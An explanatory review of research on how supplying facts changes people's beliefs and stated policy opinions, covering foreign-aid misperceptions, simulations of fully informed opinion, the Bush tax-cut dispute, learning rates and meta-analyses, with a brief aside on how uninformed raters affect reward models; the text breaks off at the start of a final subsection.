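# How supplying information changes stated preferences and policy opinions

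## What counts as supplying information, and how its effect is measured

People often have opinions on matters they know little about. Researchers have run many studies of whether supplying the missing facts changes people's survey answers, by how much, and for how long. Political scientists and economists have done most of this work, usually by giving facts to some survey respondents and not to others. Environmental economists, medical researchers and, more recently, researchers who collect training data for AI systems have run similar studies.

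The standard example of supplying information is telling Americans what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. The true share is about one percent, but Florida State University's IGC (2026), a civics institute, puts the typical guess at 20 to 25 percent across several decades of surveys. KFF (2025), an American health-policy research organisation, asked a national sample of 1,322 adults to guess the share and to say whether the country spends too much on foreign aid. They guessed 26 percent on average, and only 11 percent of them put the share at about one percent or less. KFF then told them the true figure and asked again whether the country spends too much.

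Stated preferences guide decisions in many fields, so it matters whether the people stating them know the relevant facts. Politicians and journalists treat polls as a guide to what the public wants, but a majority for cutting aid is a doubtful guide if respondents think the aid budget is twenty times its actual size. Economists who put a price on environmental damage ask people for their willingness to pay, the most money they would give up to prevent it, and the answer means little if the person doesn't know what the damage was. A patient's consent to an operation is supposed to rest on an understanding of the risks and alternatives. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments, so gaps in the judges' knowledge can affect how the systems behave.

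Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's choices to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A rater, a person paid to label data or judge outputs, sees two of the model's answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to fit a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. Under a common rule, if answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

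A choice made in ignorance counts the same in that arithmetic as one made from knowledge. Suppose one answer confidently gives the wrong dose of a drug and another clumsily gives the right one. A rater who doesn't know the dose may well pick the confident answer, and training on that choice pushes the reward model toward scoring wrong doses highly.

### Facts, arguments, cues and wording

"Telling people more" covers at least four different things, and experiments often mix them.

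The simplest kind of information is a fact, a checkable statement such as the share of the budget that goes to aid. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) distinguishes policy-specific facts from general knowledge of politics. For example, a person who can name every senator may not know how much the government spends on aid.

An argument gives a reason for or against a policy, such as that foreign aid stops epidemics before they reach American airports, or that aid money ends up with corrupt officials. An argument usually contains facts, but it also draws a conclusion about policy from them, and a listener can accept the facts without accepting that the conclusion follows.

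A cue is information about who supports or opposes a policy, such as the party cue "Republicans in Congress support this bill." This is also an easily checked fact, but researchers treat it separately because it describes the policy's supporters rather than the policy. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) groups facts and arguments together as persuasive information, which pushes attitudes toward a particular side, whereas the same cue can make one reader favour a bill and another oppose it. He concedes that the line can blur, as it did when he and his colleagues had people read a 1,000-word newspaper piece by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. The piece is nearly all argument, but it also identifies Paul as a Republican from Kentucky. Coppock counts it as persuasive information, largely because Paul was setting his plan against those of rivals in his own party's primary. That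 seems reasonable, though a Democrat who read only the byline would have received little more than a cue.

Wording is the hardest of the four to keep separate. Framing, in the strict sense, changes the wording or emphasis of a question without adding any fact. Scotto, Reifler and colleagues, in *We Spend How Much?*, ran an experiment on the border between framing and supplying information. In February 2013 they asked 1,990 Americans and 1,010 Britons about overseas aid, randomly giving each person one of four versions of the question. The plain version asked whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount. The second added the sum of money (38 billion dollars for the Americans), the third added the percentage of the budget (one percent), and the fourth added both.

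The dollar and percentage versions describe the same spending, but they differ in more than framing. The percentage version gives respondents information that the dollar version doesn't, because turning 38 billion dollars into a share requires knowing the size of the whole budget, and most people presumably don't. Comparing the percentage version with the plain one also mixes two effects, since respondents get a new fact and a nudge to think in shares instead of sums. Later experiments try to separate these effects by changing the wording while holding the facts constant.

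Even when a study supplies only bare facts, the researcher has to choose which ones. Scotto and colleagues note that the United States was among the world's largest donors in dollars but among the least generous as a share of national income. Campaigners for cuts could use the first fact, and campaigners for increases the second. A study can also supply several facts at once, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid* describes a survey briefing that gave respondents the share of the budget, the total in dollars, the yearly cost to a median taxpayer (about $60) and a comparison with other developed countries. Any effect of such a briefing on opinion can't be attributed to the one-percent budget figure alone.

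The information supplied can also be wrong. Scotto and colleagues told their British respondents that aid took 0.7 percent of the budget because the press often cited that figure at the time, but the real share was closer to 1.6 percent. The experiment still measures how people respond to a claim, whether or not the claim is correct. An information treatment, meaning facts or evidence given to a randomly chosen part of a sample, can therefore change answers without making them better informed, so someone has to check the facts separately.

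### Beliefs, opinions and acts

The woman in the foreign-aid example could change in three ways. Her beliefs, meaning what she takes to be true, would change if she came to think that the share is one percent. Her policy opinion, meaning how far she says she supports or opposes a policy, would change if she stopped wanting cuts. Her behaviour would change if, for example, she wrote to her senator or gave money to a relief charity.

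A belief can move a long way while the opinion that seems to depend on it barely moves. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, describes a standard model that makes the reason easy to see. A person's attitude is a weighted sum:

Attitude = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is how good or bad the person finds the thing on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight they give that attribute. The weights add up to 1.

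Suppose the woman rates aid from −10 to +10 on two attributes, giving it −8 for its cost and +6 for the good it does. Cost counts for 0.6 of her judgment and the good it does for 0.4, so her attitude is (−8 × 0.6) + (6 × 0.4) = −2.4, mildly against. After hearing the true share, she revises her cost rating to −2. Her attitude is then (−2 × 0.6) + (6 × 0.4) = +1.2, mildly in favour.

Her brother also thought aid took a fifth of the budget, and he also rates its cost at −8. But his main objection is that aid props up bad governments. He rates it −6 on that and gives it 0.9 of the weight, which puts him at −6.2 overall. He hears the same fact, believes it just as fully, and moves only to −5.6. Both have learned the same thing and neither has been irrational, but only she has changed sides. When an opinion barely changes after a correction, the person may have rejected the fact, or the opinion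 may never have depended on it. Only a separate question about the belief can distinguish the two.

The treatments differ roughly in which part of the same sum they change. A fact mostly changes a v. An argument can change a v or add an attribute the person hadn't considered. A change of wording can shift the weights without changing any v.

Behaviour is a further step away. Druckman points out that it doesn't always follow from an attitude, because it also depends on emotions, on what other people do and approve of, and on whether the person is able to act. Someone can come to support foreign aid without ever donating. Some research goes straight to behaviour without measuring the steps in between. When researchers tell households which wells contain arsenic, they want to know where the households then draw their water. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision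 Experiments*, note that studies in developing countries mostly measure behaviour and leave out beliefs, and they argue that this makes it harder to see why some information campaigns work better than others. Opinion surveys record stated preferences, meaning the choices, ratings or valuations that people report, but leave researchers to guess what people would do.

Information can also change how people feel about a message or the person delivering it, which is easy to mistake for a change in opinion. Coppock (2019), in an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. If the uncle had stayed home, the progressive would have put support for the wall at 2 out of 100, support for other border security at 20, and liking for the uncle at 90. After the dinner, the numbers are 1, 25 and 8. The progressive is furious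 but now supports other border security five points more. Asking people only whether they found an argument convincing will therefore confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it.

### Reading an effect

Each difference in the Thanksgiving story is a treatment effect, meaning the answer a person gives after the treatment minus the answer the same person would have given without it. In real life, nobody can observe both answers. KFF asked the same people before and after they heard the fact, but answering once can itself affect the second answer. People may want to stay consistent, or may guess what the pollster hopes to hear, which researchers call a demand effect. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the fact.

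The usual remedy is to assign the information at random. With enough people, the group that gets it (the treatment group) and the group that doesn't (the control group) will be alike on average in party, schooling, temper and every other trait, measured or not. The difference between their average answers then estimates the average treatment effect. Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, since only the treatment group has seen the information and can wonder why it was shown.

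For a yes-or-no question, the effect is measured in percentage points. If 60 percent of the control group and 50 percent of the treatment group want cuts, the effect is minus 10 percentage points, which means support is one-sixth lower than in the control group.

For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. This lets them compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point one. Suppose people rate their support for aid from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations then raises the average by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, to 52.5. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points. This matches Coppock's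 benchmark for a small effect, about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation.

The size of an effect reported in standard deviations depends on how much people's answers vary. A shift of 2.5 points is 0.1 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25, but 0.25 if people mostly agree and the standard deviation is 10. The reported effect is then two and a half times as big, even though answers moved by the same number of points.

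Detecting small effects also requires large samples. With the usual test, an experiment needs nearly 1,600 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If a study with 200 people per group finds no effect, that is very weak evidence against an effect of that size.

An average effect doesn't show how much each person moved. A shift of 2.5 points could mean that everyone moved 2.5 points, or that one person in ten moved 25 and the rest stayed where they were. An average of zero could mean that nobody moved, or that half the sample went up six points and the other half went down six. Opposite shifts can occur simply because people start with different misperceptions. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment that told people their true position in the income distribution. Some had placed themselves too high and others too low, so the correct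 information moved them in opposite directions and muted the average effect. Similarly, telling Americans that immigrants make up 12 percent of the population corrects someone who guessed 5 percent upward and someone who guessed 30 percent downward.

Researchers can solve this problem by asking people to guess the fact before telling them. They can then predict which way each person should move and calculate a learning rate, which is the share of the gap between guess and fact that closes. Haaland and colleagues point out that the guesses can also help explain why people moved. If the people with the worst guesses move the most, the fact itself probably caused the change, but if everyone moves by a similar amount however accurate their guess was, the treatment may only have drawn their attention to the subject.

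Three questions remain about these effects. The first is how large they are, both on beliefs and on the opinions that supposedly rest on those beliefs. The second is how long they last. An effect of 4 points on the day and 1 point a month later has a persistence of 25 percent, but most experiments include no follow-up measurement. The third is whether people who start on opposite sides of an issue shift in the same direction when they hear the same information, or whether some of them move away from the position it supports.

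## Simulating what a fully informed public would think

Researchers can give people a few facts about one policy in an experiment, but they can't turn a national sample into experts on politics or rerun an old election with better-informed voters. Political scientists have instead tried to estimate "fully informed opinion", meaning what people would say if they all scored at the top of a knowledge test, using people who already know a lot about politics as a guide. They take an ordinary survey that asked people both what they know and what they want, then use a computer to simulate how the answers would change if everyone were fully informed, without giving respondents any new information.

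### From a quiz to an estimate

Researchers start by scoring each person's political knowledge. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, whose 1996 book *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters* helped establish the method, used a set of factual questions. Typical questions ask which party controls Congress or what office a named politician holds. Researchers usually count "don't know" as a wrong answer.

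Adding up the correct answers gives a usable score, but it treats an easy question and a hard one alike. The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, recommends a more careful method called item response theory. Each person has a knowledge level θ, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates people who know more from people who know less. The chance of a correct answer is then

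1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the same curve that turns a difference in reward scores into a rater's predicted choice. Ahlstrom-Vij fits it to four quiz questions from a British election survey of 34,366 people. His easiest question has b = −1.91 and a = 1.36, so a person of average knowledge has a 93 percent chance of getting it right, and a person one standard deviation below average has a 78 percent chance. For another question, with b = −0.44 and a = 2.82, the same two people have chances of 78 percent and 17 percent. A correct answer to that question is much better evidence of how well informed someone is, and the method gives it more weight.

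The next step is a regression, which finds the equation that best predicts people's opinions from their knowledge and their other traits. With knowledge K running from 0 to 1 and a single trait X, it looks like this:

Chance of support = F(α + βK + γX + δKX)

F is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Real models include perhaps twenty traits, such as age, sex, race, income, schooling, religion and region. The last term, δKX, is an interaction that allows knowledge to be associated with more support for a policy in one group and less in another.

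The researcher then changes everyone's K to 1, leaves their other traits alone, and uses the equation to predict what each of them would say. For a poor woman of 30 who got one question right, the equation predicts the opinion of similar people who got them all right. The average of these predictions is the fully informed opinion, which the researcher compares with the opinion the survey recorded.

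This invented example shows the arithmetic, using straight lines instead of the curve F. Group A is 60 percent of the public, has an average knowledge (K) of 0.4, and supports a policy at a rate of 0.60 − 0.30K. Group B is the other 40 percent, has an average knowledge of 0.7, and supports the policy at a rate of 0.30 + 0.20K.

- At their actual knowledge, 48 percent of A and 44 percent of B support the policy. Overall support is 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 44 = 46.4 percent.
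- With K = 1 for everyone, 30 percent of A and 50 percent of B support it. Overall support is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38.0 percent.

In the simulation, then, ignorance adds more than eight points to support for the policy. If the researcher had left out the interaction and given both groups the average slope of −0.10, the estimate would have been 41.6 percent, and the model would have predicted that support in group B would fall as its members learned more, when it actually rises.

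A bigger problem is that the equation only describes how opinions differ between people who know more and people who know less. Suppose half of group A's slope has nothing to do with knowledge. Perhaps people in A who enjoy politics learn more about it and also dislike this policy. Teaching the rest of A the facts wouldn't make them enjoy politics, so only half the slope should count. Support in A would then fall to 39 percent, and overall support to 43.4 percent. The true effect would be 3 points, not 8.4, and researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the survey.

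### Votes and policy opinions

The best-known use of the method is a 1996 study of American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Bartels explains in *The Irrational Electorate* that he wrote it to test a popular defence of ignorant voters, which holds that they don't need to know much because they can rely on shortcuts such as party labels and endorsements from groups they trust. If the shortcuts work, badly informed voters should vote the same way as well-informed voters with similar characteristics.

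Actual votes fell about halfway between how people would have voted if fully informed and how they would have voted by tossing a coin. The typical gap between a voter's actual and fully informed chances of supporting a candidate was around ten percentage points. For example, a voter with a 70 percent chance of voting Republican if fully informed might in fact have had a 60 percent chance.

Individual errors can cancel out across millions of voters if the voters make them independently. The eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet showed that, under this condition, a majority of jurors will very probably reach the right verdict even if each juror does only slightly better than chance. But Bartels points out that voters who see the same advertisement or misunderstand the same fact will err in the same direction. He estimated that the actual popular vote differed from the fully informed one by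 three points on average. By his estimates, incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better.

How bad this is depends on the standard used. Bartels also describes work by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who took each voter's party loyalty and policy positions as given and asked only whether the vote matched them. By that test, about 70 percent of people voted correctly. The test is easier because a voter with badly mistaken views on policy can pass it by choosing the candidate who shares them.

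In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied the same method to policy opinions, using more than forty questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. He found that ignorance often distorts public opinion as measured by polls, making the public look more progressive on some issues than it would if fully informed, and more conservative on others. In his 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, he found a rough pattern in these differences. Fully informed opinion was more liberal on social questions such as abortion, but more sceptical of government spending and regulation.

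The distortion comes partly from the low average level of knowledge and partly from its uneven spread. In Ahlstrom-Vij's British data, men scored 0.09 on the knowledge scale and women −0.35, after he adjusted for age, schooling and income. People over 65 scored 0.40, while those aged 26 to 35 scored −0.56. If knowledge helps people connect their interests and values to a policy, a poll reflects the considered views of older men fairly well and those of young women rather badly, even when the sample includes both groups in the right proportions.

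The method has also been used in other countries. Ahlstrom-Vij lists simulations in which full information would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. His own simulation of the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union turned the minority for Remain into a majority. The number of changed outcomes is a poor measure of how much knowledge matters, because a shift of three points can reverse a close election but not a landslide. The British vote was 52 to 48, so a fairly small error in the model could also have produced the reversal.

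### The argument over the Bush tax cut

The fiercest dispute about these simulations was over the large tax cut that President George W. Bush signed in 2001. About two-thirds of the people who offered an opinion on it in the 2002 American National Election Study were in favour. Larry Bartels used that survey in a 2005 article, *Homer Gets a Tax Cut*, and found that better-informed respondents liked the tax cut less. He concluded that the plurality in its favour was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance."

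Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2005), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, reanalysed the same data. They noticed that Bartels's equation controlled for party but contained no interaction between party and knowledge, so it assumed that learning more would move a Republican and a Democrat by the same amount in the same direction. When they split the sample by party, this assumption failed badly. The measure of knowledge here was the interviewer's impression of how well informed the respondent was, and the table gives the percentage in favour of the tax cut at each level.

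| Interviewer's rating | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average or below | 70 | 54 | 89 | 51 | 82 |
| Fairly high | 69 | 39 | 91 | 41 | 85 |
| Very high | 67 | 35 | 96 | 37 | 88 |

As the rating rises, support drops steeply among Democrats and liberals and goes up slightly among Republicans and conservatives, though in the regressions Lupia and colleagues couldn't distinguish that rise from zero. The best-informed Republicans were almost unanimous, so their support is hard to attribute to ignorance. The critics think well-informed people simply disagreed about whether growth was worth more inequality. They add that Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and Alan Blinder, an economist who had advised President Clinton, both endorsed the tax cut.

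In his reply, *Homer Gets a Warm Hug* (2007), Bartels accepts that well-informed Republicans and conservatives strongly supported the tax cut. But his original claim was about the public as a whole, and he argues that his critics' own analysis still implies that a fully informed public would have been "lukewarm, at best."

The regressions that Lupia and colleagues published can be used to check this. Their scale seems to run from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Ignoring the small terms for income and question wording, their equations predict that, among people with top-rated knowledge, a Democrat would score 1.013 − 1.567 = −0.55 and a Republican 0.648 + 0.102 = 0.75. Weighting these by the number of people in each party gives about 0.12, compared with 0.47 from the same calculation for people of average knowledge. So, at least in these equations, Bartels is right that informed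 support for the tax cut would be lukewarm even when the parties are allowed to differ.

The raw percentages support the critics' case much better than the regressions do. If every Democrat had supported the tax cut at the rate of the best-informed Democrats, and every Republican at the rate of the best-informed Republicans, overall support would have fallen from 69 percent to 67 percent. The regressions probably produce a bigger drop because they combine interviewers' ratings from two separate interviews. Researchers do this to keep people's answers about the tax cut from influencing the rating, but it can also make the estimated slope much steeper. The same survey can therefore show an informed public backing the tax cut either by two to one or only barely, depending on how the researcher handles the interviewers' ratings.

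In both calculations, most of the change comes from Democrats. In the raw percentages, support is 19 points lower among the best-informed Democrats than among less-informed Democrats, and 7 points higher among the best-informed Republicans, so the gap between the parties is 35 points among the less informed and 61 among the best informed. If knowledge caused that difference, informing the public would widen the partisan gap.

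### Whether knowledge is the cause

Knowledge may not be the reason that better-informed Democrats support the tax cut less, since at least three explanations fit that pattern. A well-informed Democrat might oppose the tax cut because she knows how much of the money went to the rich. She might also oppose it because she knows that her party's leaders did, which is a party cue and not a fact about the policy. Or she might follow politics closely because she already has firm liberal views, in which case her views led to her knowledge.

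Controlling for traits deals with some of this, but it relies on the equation having the right shape. Matching relies on that less. The researcher pairs each well-informed person with a badly informed one of similar age, schooling, income and so on, then compares opinions within the pairs. If a 60-year-old professor has no badly informed match, the researcher can leave the professor out, whereas a regression would estimate an ignorant professor's opinion by extrapolating from other people. Sekhon used matching to study voting in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* and concluded that the importance of information differs between democracies, so findings from American elections may not hold elsewhere.

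Ahlstrom-Vij defends the simulations with a related technique, propensity weighting. He estimates each person's chance of being well informed from their age, sex, schooling and income, then uses that chance to reweight the sample. Suppose 20 in every 100 young women without qualifications are well informed. In the usual version, each of those 20 counts five times and each of the other 80 counts 1.25 times, so the informed and uninformed groups both add up to 100. After every group is weighted this way, well-informed people are no longer more likely to be older, richer or male. The researcher then runs the regression on the reweighted sample, still controlling for those traits. Because the weighting and the regression both adjust for the traits, the estimate can still be accurate if one of them is wrong.

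That is a real improvement, but neither weighting nor matching can balance a trait that the survey didn't measure. In the invented example, the people in group A who enjoyed politics would still have learned more and disliked the policy more, and the estimate would still have been 38.0 percent when the right answer was 43.4. People who can name the Speaker of the House probably differ from their neighbours of the same age and income in curiosity, in confidence, and perhaps in how much they value authority or equality. A simulation that sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum may partly be giving everyone these other traits too.

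The same doubt applies to a more ambitious use of the method. Ahlstrom-Vij reasoned that if America had entered a "post-truth era", knowledge should make less and less difference to what people want. He ran the simulation on American surveys from 2004 to 2016, and the effect of information shrank over that period for party preference and for opinions on immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws. He takes this as some evidence of a post-truth era, but the gap between informed and uninformed opinion would also shrink if the uninformed were catching up. Support for same-sex adoption, for instance, could have started among people who follow the news and then spread to everyone else. Party positions might also have become so obvious that even inattentive voters could follow them.

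### What a fully informed person knows

Even if knowledge is the cause, it isn't obvious what the imaginary public has learned. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, places his work in a tradition that identifies people's interests with their fully informed preferences. He quotes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who describes these as the preferences people would have with perfect information. Her standard includes the hindsight they would gain from living with the results of each choice, and no one has ever had that kind of information about a tax cut or a referendum.

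These measures of knowledge fall far short of the ideal of full information. In Ahlstrom-Vij's British example, people count as informed if they answer four quiz questions correctly, and 46 percent of the sample did. He warns readers to keep in mind that the questions are fairly easy when they interpret the results. The interviewers in the tax-cut survey were even more generous. After the first interview, they rated fewer than one respondent in ten below average in knowledge, which is mathematically possible but suggests they were being polite. Lupia and colleagues conclude that, if the ratings are accurate, nearly all the support for the tax cut came from people with at least average knowledge.

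This matters more if someone plans to act on the estimates. In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) proposes letting everyone keep the vote, then using a statistical model to convert the votes into what the public would have wanted if informed. He argues that this would solve the problem of public ignorance and still be legitimate. The tax-cut dispute suggests that such a system would be hard to run. Someone would have to choose the quiz, the traits and the interactions, and in 2002 reasonable choices differed enough to turn a two-to-one majority into a near tie.

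General knowledge of politics is also an unreliable measure of knowledge about a particular policy. Lupia and colleagues observe that the tax-cut analysis didn't use a single factual question about the tax cut, so it never showed that supporters had misunderstood anything. People who do well on a civics quiz can still be wrong about the facts that matter to a policy. Bartels reports that in 1988 most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 percent to 4.1 percent. In 1996 most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. He adds that such misperceptions are often most common among people who are otherwise well informed. Simulating a public with the highest level of general knowledge could therefore spread some partisan errors along with the facts.

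The simulations are most useful for finding opinions that might depend on knowledge. They can cover dozens of questions at little expense and can be applied to elections held decades ago. When well-informed and badly informed people of the same background hold different views on a policy, ignorance is a plausible cause. Confirming it requires giving people the facts and seeing whether their answers change, as Gilens did when he gave specific facts about a policy to randomly chosen respondents.

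## Survey experiments that give people facts about policy

Gilens told some Americans that the crime rate had been falling, or how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, and compared their opinions with those of people who weren't told. People who heard that crime was falling were clearly less keen to spend more on prisons, and people who heard the size of the aid budget were clearly less keen to cut it. The effects were largest among those who already scored highest on general political knowledge. This casts some doubt on the simulations, which use such people as a guide to what an informed public would think, because many of them evidently lacked the relevant facts too and changed their minds on hearing them.

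### From a guess to a learning rate

Many later experiments also measure what people believe. Everyone guesses a figure, and a randomly chosen half then sees the true one. Everyone then guesses again, or answers a closely related question, before giving an opinion on the policy.

Some researchers give the control group a different true fact instead of nothing. In a study of recession fears, for example, both groups can see a real professional forecast, one gloomier than the other. Haaland and colleagues point out that both groups then read new information, so a difference between them is more likely to come from its content. But this design needs two true facts that point in different directions, and a quantity like the aid budget has only one true figure. Policymakers also usually want to know the effect of telling people something rather than nothing.

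To estimate the learning rate, Haaland and colleagues recommend this regression:

Updatingᵢ = β₀ + β₁(Treatmentᵢ × Gapᵢ) + β₂Treatmentᵢ + β₃Gapᵢ + εᵢ

Updating is person i's second guess minus the first. Treatment is 1 if the person saw the true figure and 0 otherwise. Gap is the true figure minus the first guess, and ε covers everything else that affects the second guess. The control group matters because people often improve on their first guess without help, by thinking harder or correcting a typing error. β₃ measures the share of the gap they close this way. β₂ measures any shift in the treatment group that doesn't depend on the gap. β₁ is the learning rate, the extra share of the gap that closes because people saw the figure.

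Suppose people guess that aid takes 20 percent of the budget when the true figure is 1 percent, a gap of −19 points. When asked again, the control group lowers its guess by 1.9 points, and the group shown the true figure lowers its guess by 11.4. The information accounts for the 9.5-point difference, which is half the gap, so the learning rate is 0.5.

A learning rate below 1 doesn't have to mean that people are stubborn. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for combining old evidence with new, gives weight to each source according to its precision. If a person's uncertainty about both the guess and the supplied figure follows a bell curve, then the weight on the new figure is

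β₁ = σ²(guess) / (σ²(guess) + σ²(figure))

where each σ is a standard deviation. Someone who thinks her guess of 20 could easily be off by 10 points, and that the researcher's figure could be off by just as much, gives the figure a weight of 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. Someone who makes the same guess but thinks it is off by only 5 points gives the figure a weight of 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2 and comes down to just 16.2. So people who are confidently wrong learn less from a correction than people who know that they are guessing, and people who distrust the source learn less than people who trust it.

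Immediate learning rates vary enormously. Those that Haaland and colleagues collected mostly run from 0.08 to 0.88, with one estimate of zero.

| What people estimated | What they learned | Immediate learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living in a city | Statistics on that city | 0.88 |
| Inflation in the United States | Current inflation statistics | 0.84 |
| National debt as a share of the economy | The true share | 0.62 |
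| Inflation over the next year | Average professional forecast | 0.39 |
| Chance of a recession | One professional forecast | 0.32 |
| Growth in house prices | Past growth in house prices | 0.18, but 0 in a five-year version |
| Own earnings after different degrees | Average earnings after those degrees | 0.08 |

The rates tend to be higher when the fact directly answers the question. Someone who reads the official figure for the national debt has little reason to keep her own guess, but a student can accept the average earnings of engineers and still expect to earn more or less than that. Inflation is a partial exception. Americans relied heavily on the current rate to predict the future one, though Argentines responded about half as much to similar statistics (0.43). Nearly all of these experiments deal with economic expectations, and the one on the national debt is the closest to the policy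 facts in most opinion research.

In the aid example, people misjudged the share of spending by 19 points, and the information lowered their estimate by 9.5 points. If each point of believed spending adds 0.3 percentage points to support for cutting aid, that support falls by 9.5 × 0.3 = 2.85 percentage points.

On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a 2.85-point effect is about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 5,000 people per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. With 700 per group, the chance of detecting a 2.85-point effect is about one in five.

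Researchers can also estimate the effect of a one-point change in belief by dividing the change in opinion by the change in belief, which here gives 2.85/9.5 = 0.3. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, because the randomly assigned information is the instrument that changes the belief. Haaland and colleagues describe a study of home owners that used this method and found that the chance of selling within six months fell by 2.5 points for each extra percentage point of expected growth in house prices. The method works only if the information affects the outcome solely through that belief.

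Opposite errors can cancel out completely in an average. Suppose again that immigrants make up 12 percent of the population, and that half the sample guesses 22 percent and the other half 2 percent. With a learning rate of 0.5, the high guessers come down to 17 percent and the low guessers go up to 7. If each point of perceived immigrant share adds 0.3 points to support for restricting immigration, support falls by 1.5 points among the high guessers and rises by 1.5 among the low guessers. The average belief stays at 12 percent and the average opinion doesn't change. If three-quarters of the sample had guessed high, average support would have fallen by 0.75 points, half the size of each person's change. The regression estimates a learning rate of 0.5 in both cases, because it compares each person's change in belief with the error in their first guess.

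### Beliefs change more than opinions

Real experiments show the same drop between belief and opinion, and it is often much steeper than in the invented example.

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans online and showed some of them accurate information about the income distribution and taxes. Those who saw it were 12 percentage points more likely to think that inequality had increased, but Haaland and colleagues report that the information left policy preferences largely unchanged. The exception was the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances. Support for it roughly doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

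In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso told people in France, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States how hard it is for poor children to get ahead. They asked how likely a child born into the poorest fifth of families is to remain there as an adult, and the information raised the average answer by 9.7 percentage points. People became much more pessimistic, but Haaland and colleagues describe the average effect on policy preferences as essentially zero. This is partly because people on the left and right reacted differently, which the next section covers.

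In survey experiments, information has failed most persistently to change opinions about immigration. Americans greatly overestimate the number of immigrants. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over eleven years that tested whether learning the real figure would make people less worried. People who saw the correct share lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they already dislike immigration, rather than the reverse. If so, correcting the estimate would not address the cause of the dislike.

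Single experiments can mislead, so several teams have counted or pooled the results of many. Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom (2024), in *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization*, reviewed 59 studies that gave people facts about matters such as inequality, education or immigration and then asked about redistribution, for example through taxes on the rich or a higher minimum wage. The studies contained 119 information treatments and 185 estimates of the effect on policy preferences. Of these estimates, 117 (63 percent) showed no statistically significant effect, 42 showed a significant increase in support for redistribution, and 26 showed a significant decrease.

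Only 32 of the 119 treatments came with a direct measure of whether people had learned the fact, and in 31 of those they had. So a failure to learn probably explains few of the null results, although nobody checked in the other 87.

An estimate can be null because the sample was too small to detect a real effect, so the 63 percent of estimates that were null shouldn't be read as the share of facts that make no difference. If every treatment moved opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, and every experiment had the 700 people per group that Haaland and colleagues recommend, about 54 percent of the estimates would still be null. If no treatment had any effect, chance alone would produce about 9 significant results out of 185, compared with the actual 68. The count is therefore equally consistent with many facts having small effects and with a few facts having large effects and the rest having none.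 Some of the 185 estimates also come from the same people answering several questions, so they aren't independent.

Pooling effect sizes avoids some of this trouble. Marino and colleagues describe a 2021 meta-analysis by Ciani and colleagues at the OECD, which combined 36 studies of information about inequality. It found that the information had a sizeable effect on how people perceive inequality and how much it concerns them, but a rather small effect on their demand for redistribution.

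A similar loss occurs when changing one belief is meant to change another. Many campaigns tell the public that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, hoping that people will then believe it themselves, which is still a step short of supporting a policy such as a carbon tax. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments with messages of this kind about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The messages raised people's estimates of the scientific consensus by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12, less than a quarter as much.

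### Why opinions move less

The simplest explanation is that people decide based on their values, like the brother in the foreign-aid example, who gave little weight to cost. An experiment on information campaigns themselves is an unusually clear case.

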